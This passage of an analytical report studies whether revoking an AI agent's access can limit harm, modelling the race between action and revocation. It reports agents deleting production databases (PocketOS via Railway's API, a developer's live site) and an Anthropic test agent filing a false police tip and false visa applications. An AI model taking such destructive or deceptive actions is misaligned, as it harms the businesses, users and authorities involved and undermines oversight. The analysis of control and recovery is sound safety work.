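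The recovery is well supported, since Crane had publicly attacked Railway the day before and had no reason to flatter it. The claim that nothing was missing comes mainly from Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the restoration was "apparently in full".

The deletion turned out to be hard to recover rather than irreversible on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, because another organisation had to restore the data. Most of the delay seems to have come from reaching the right person. Crane says he alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, but none of these accounts explains why more than a day passed before the contact from which he and Cooper count their 30 minutes.

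The recovery couldn't undo what had happened in the meantime. The outage lasted about 12,000 times as long as the deletion, and the rental firms had already been through a chaotic Saturday. Friday's database also wouldn't have contained anything people entered over the weekend, so PocketOS would have had to merge the two versions instead of just restoring the old one.

Crane's post also includes a "confession" in which the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation, largely from the same log Crane could read.

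### One deletion, two routes

A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel the scheduled deletion through an emailed link. The agent used Railway's API, the interface for programs, which deleted volumes immediately.

Railway's staff already knew about this difference. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer described deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Nobody in the thread said whether the customer got the data back.

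A volume deleted through the dashboard could be restored for two days, while one deleted through the API was hard to recover at best, even if the permission, the volume and the length of access were the same. A label such as "can delete volumes" is therefore too coarse to measure an agent's power. The two-day restore window was also on the wrong route for limiting damage by agents, since Abdelwahab notes that agents tend to use the API and people tend to use the dashboard.

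A delay of this kind moves the commit point to two days after the request. Revoking the agent's access in between doesn't necessarily cancel the deletion, because it is already in Railway's queue and someone has to follow the link to cancel it. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the window for cancelling will have closed 15 hours earlier, on Sunday evening.

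After the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced that deletions through the API would have the same 48-hour window. In another support thread, sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, an employee repeated this. Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward".

A later case casts some doubt on Abdelwahab's statement that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not a customer configures any. whoszsubham (2026), in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, reports deleting a live project by mistake on 18 June, using Railway's command-line tool. Someone who appears to be on Railway's staff replied that deletions through the command line or the API are still immediate and permanent, that the customer had configured no backups, and that the only hope of recovery was that Railway's storage system hadn't yet cleared the disk space.

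The June customer deleted a whole project rather than a single volume, so the command may have taken a path that the fix didn't cover, or the reply may have been out of date. Either way, a company that wants to know $q$ for its own agent should test it rather than rely on the provider's announcement. It could create a volume of dummy data, delete it by the route its agent would use, and try to recover it.

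### The race between action and revocation

Could anyone have revoked the agent's access in time? Suppose the time from the start of a harmful action to revocation is random, with an exponential distribution and a mean of $m$. This means that revocation is equally likely to come at any moment, however long the action has been running. An action that takes time $t$ then finishes before revocation with probability

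$$P(\text{action finishes first}) = e^{-t/m}$$

With a mean of ten minutes, the chances are as follows.

| Time the action takes | Chance that it finishes before revocation |
|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 98.5% |
| 1 minute | 90.5% |
| 10 minutes | 36.8% |
| 1 hour | 0.25% |

Revocation is therefore almost useless against a deletion like the one at PocketOS, but very effective against a single action that takes an hour. To have an even chance of stopping a nine-second action, a company would need to revoke access within 13 seconds on average, and a 99% chance would require an average of about two seconds. Only software could react that fast, and software that can recognise a harmful deletion within two seconds might as well check the request before it goes through.

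An action made up of many small parts falls between these extremes. Suppose an agent sends 360 wrong payments over an hour, one every ten seconds. It has only a 0.25% chance of sending them all, but on average about 60 go out before its access is revoked. Revocation therefore prevents about five-sixths of the loss, and the company has to recover the rest.

The exponential distribution is convenient but not very realistic. It allows revocation in the first few seconds, before anyone would have noticed anything, so the true figure for a nine-second action is probably higher than 98.5%. It also makes very long delays too rare. Suppose someone is watching 80% of the time and revokes access after ten minutes on average, but nobody looks for eight hours the rest of the time. A one-hour action then finishes about 20% of the time instead of 0.25%, almost entirely because of the periods when nobody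 is watching.

The time to revocation must also include the time it takes to notice the damage. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report based on a developer's Reddit post, describes a slower deletion from July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal web project and let it run commands unsupervised. The agent mistook the live database for a disposable copy and within about ten minutes wiped all 22 tables, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

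According to the table, a developer who reacts within ten minutes on average would stop a ten-minute action 63% of the time. But in this case, the first sign of trouble was a message from the agent saying that it might have done damage. A second message confirmed that the database was gone. By then, revoking the agent's access could not prevent the deletion. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild parts of the site. This account comes from one person's post, so it illustrates how such a loss can happen but supports few conclusions beyond that.

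### A lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased an entire edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about five weeks before its premiere. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server.

Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed the edited files were gone and blamed human factors and a failed backup system. The raw footage survived. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027, a delay of at least 40 days, so that Mastiff could edit the season again.

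AI's role is much less certain. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting on its own. Later that day, TV4 announced that its investigation had found a human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes a flat denial from Lindqvist.

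This case shouldn't count as evidence of what AI agents do, because the claim that an agent deleted the TV show's edit currently depends on anonymous sources, and TV4, the only organisation known to have investigated, denies it. A human error could in principle include giving an agent too much access, but TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

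The case is still evidence about repair, because a deletion is just as damaging when the backup fails, whoever caused it. The loss of the season is compensable at best, since Mastiff can produce another edit but not the same one. One of Aftonbladet's sources put the lost work at several hundred days. Nobody has said how long the deletion took or what permissions were involved, so we can't tell whether revoking access could have saved any of the work.

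### A false tip to the police

Observator News also reports that during a test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted made-up information about an unsolved murder to a US police website. The Insider mentions the same tip and reports that agents run by Anthropic filed 20 incomplete and false visa applications with the US State Department. Both outlets refer to a report by Anthropic, which gives the claims some credibility because a company has little reason to invent such things about its own product.

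The access was probably trivial, since anyone can normally fill in a public tip form. Revoking it after the message was sent would have achieved nothing. If Anthropic told the police that the tip was false before anyone acted on it, an officer might lose a few minutes. If detectives had already questioned someone, an apology wouldn't undo that. Neither outlet reports what the police did with the tip.

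A list of an agent's credentials can understate its power. An agent with only a web browser and no credentials can submit forms to thousands of organisations, and its principal cannot control what happens to the forms afterwards.

### Why cases are a poor guide to frequency

Someone who read only these reports might conclude that revocation never works. But people rarely write about the deletion that they stopped in time.

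Case reports can't show how much harm revocation prevents or how often agents cause lasting damage. Suppose agents begin 1,000 mistaken deletions in a year, companies stop 900 of them by revoking access, and one in ten of the remaining 100 becomes public. Readers will see ten cases, all of which revocation failed to stop. They would also see ten if agents had begun only 100 mistaken deletions and nobody had stopped any. The samples of tool calls discussed earlier are a better source for estimating how often lasting damage occurs, despite their flaws.

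These case reports also don't show how bad such damage typically is. Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. If an agent deletes a test database and someone quickly restores it, the incident won't attract that much attention, so the public cases are likely to be among the worst.

Incidents can also look worse than they were, because the first version of a story spreads further than the correction. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident register, records "significant data loss". The owner has since recovered the database, so a researcher who judged severity from that summary would wrongly count it as lost. Sources also disagree on the date. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April, which fits Crane's post, but Leib calls the Sunday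 of the recovery "the day after the initial incident".

Many of the other examples come from people or companies with a stake in the matter. Crane lists several more deletions by Cursor agents, including one that he says cost $57,000, but he wrote the list while he was angry with Cursor and had already contacted lawyers. Counts from AI companies may instead be too low, because the company decides where to look and what to call an incident. The 20 visa applications Anthropic found, for example, may not be all there were. These lists and counts are useful for finding cases, but each case needs checking, and adding them up doesn't give a rate.

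### Votes held for a single transaction

Most of these cases involved weak backups or careless permissions as well as brief access, so it is hard to say how much the length of access mattered. Its effect is easier to isolate in a 2022 theft that did not involve AI.

Beanstalk was a financial project on the Ethereum blockchain. Users who deposited tokens received votes in proportion to their deposits, and used those votes to decide what the project's software should do, including with the funds it held. On 17 April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency through flash loans. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower has to repay it within the same blockchain transaction. Otherwise, the whole transaction fails and the loan never takes place.

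The attacker deposited the borrowed money, which gave them more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to approve a proposal that transferred Beanstalk's funds to them. They then repaid the loans. Reports at the time put the project's losses at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $80 million. The figures differ partly because Beanstalk's own token collapsed. As far as is publicly known, the attacker never returned the money.

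The attacker's voting power lasted for one transaction. On a blockchain, all the steps of a transaction take effect together or not at all, so nobody could have intervened between the deposit and the theft. In the formula for the race, $t$ is zero and the action finishes first with probability 1, however fast the defenders are. A measure of power that weighted votes by how long they were held would rank the attacker below an ordinary user who held 1% of the votes for a year, even though that user could not have moved any of the project's funds alone.

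Beanstalk's rules required a proposal to wait a day before an emergency vote could approve it, so the attacker submitted the proposal a day before the attack. Anyone could have read it during that day and raised the alarm. The plan took about 24 hours, even though the attacker could use the voting power as soon as they acquired it. A defender who looked only at who held the votes would have seen nothing unusual until the attack was over.

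If Beanstalk had counted only votes that a user had held for at least a day, flash loans would have been useless to the attacker, because a flash loan must be repaid within the transaction that issues it. The attacker would have needed $1 billion of their own, or an ordinary loan with collateral, and would have had to leave the money in the project long enough for other users to react. A principal can likewise limit the power that short access gives an AI agent, for instance by letting it request a large payment only after it has held the relevant permission for a day, or by delaying the payment itself.

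The flash lenders lost nothing. They lent the thief about $1 billion for a single transaction, and the software would have cancelled the loan if the thief had not repaid it by the end. This guarantee did not protect Beanstalk's depositors, whose funds left in the same transaction.
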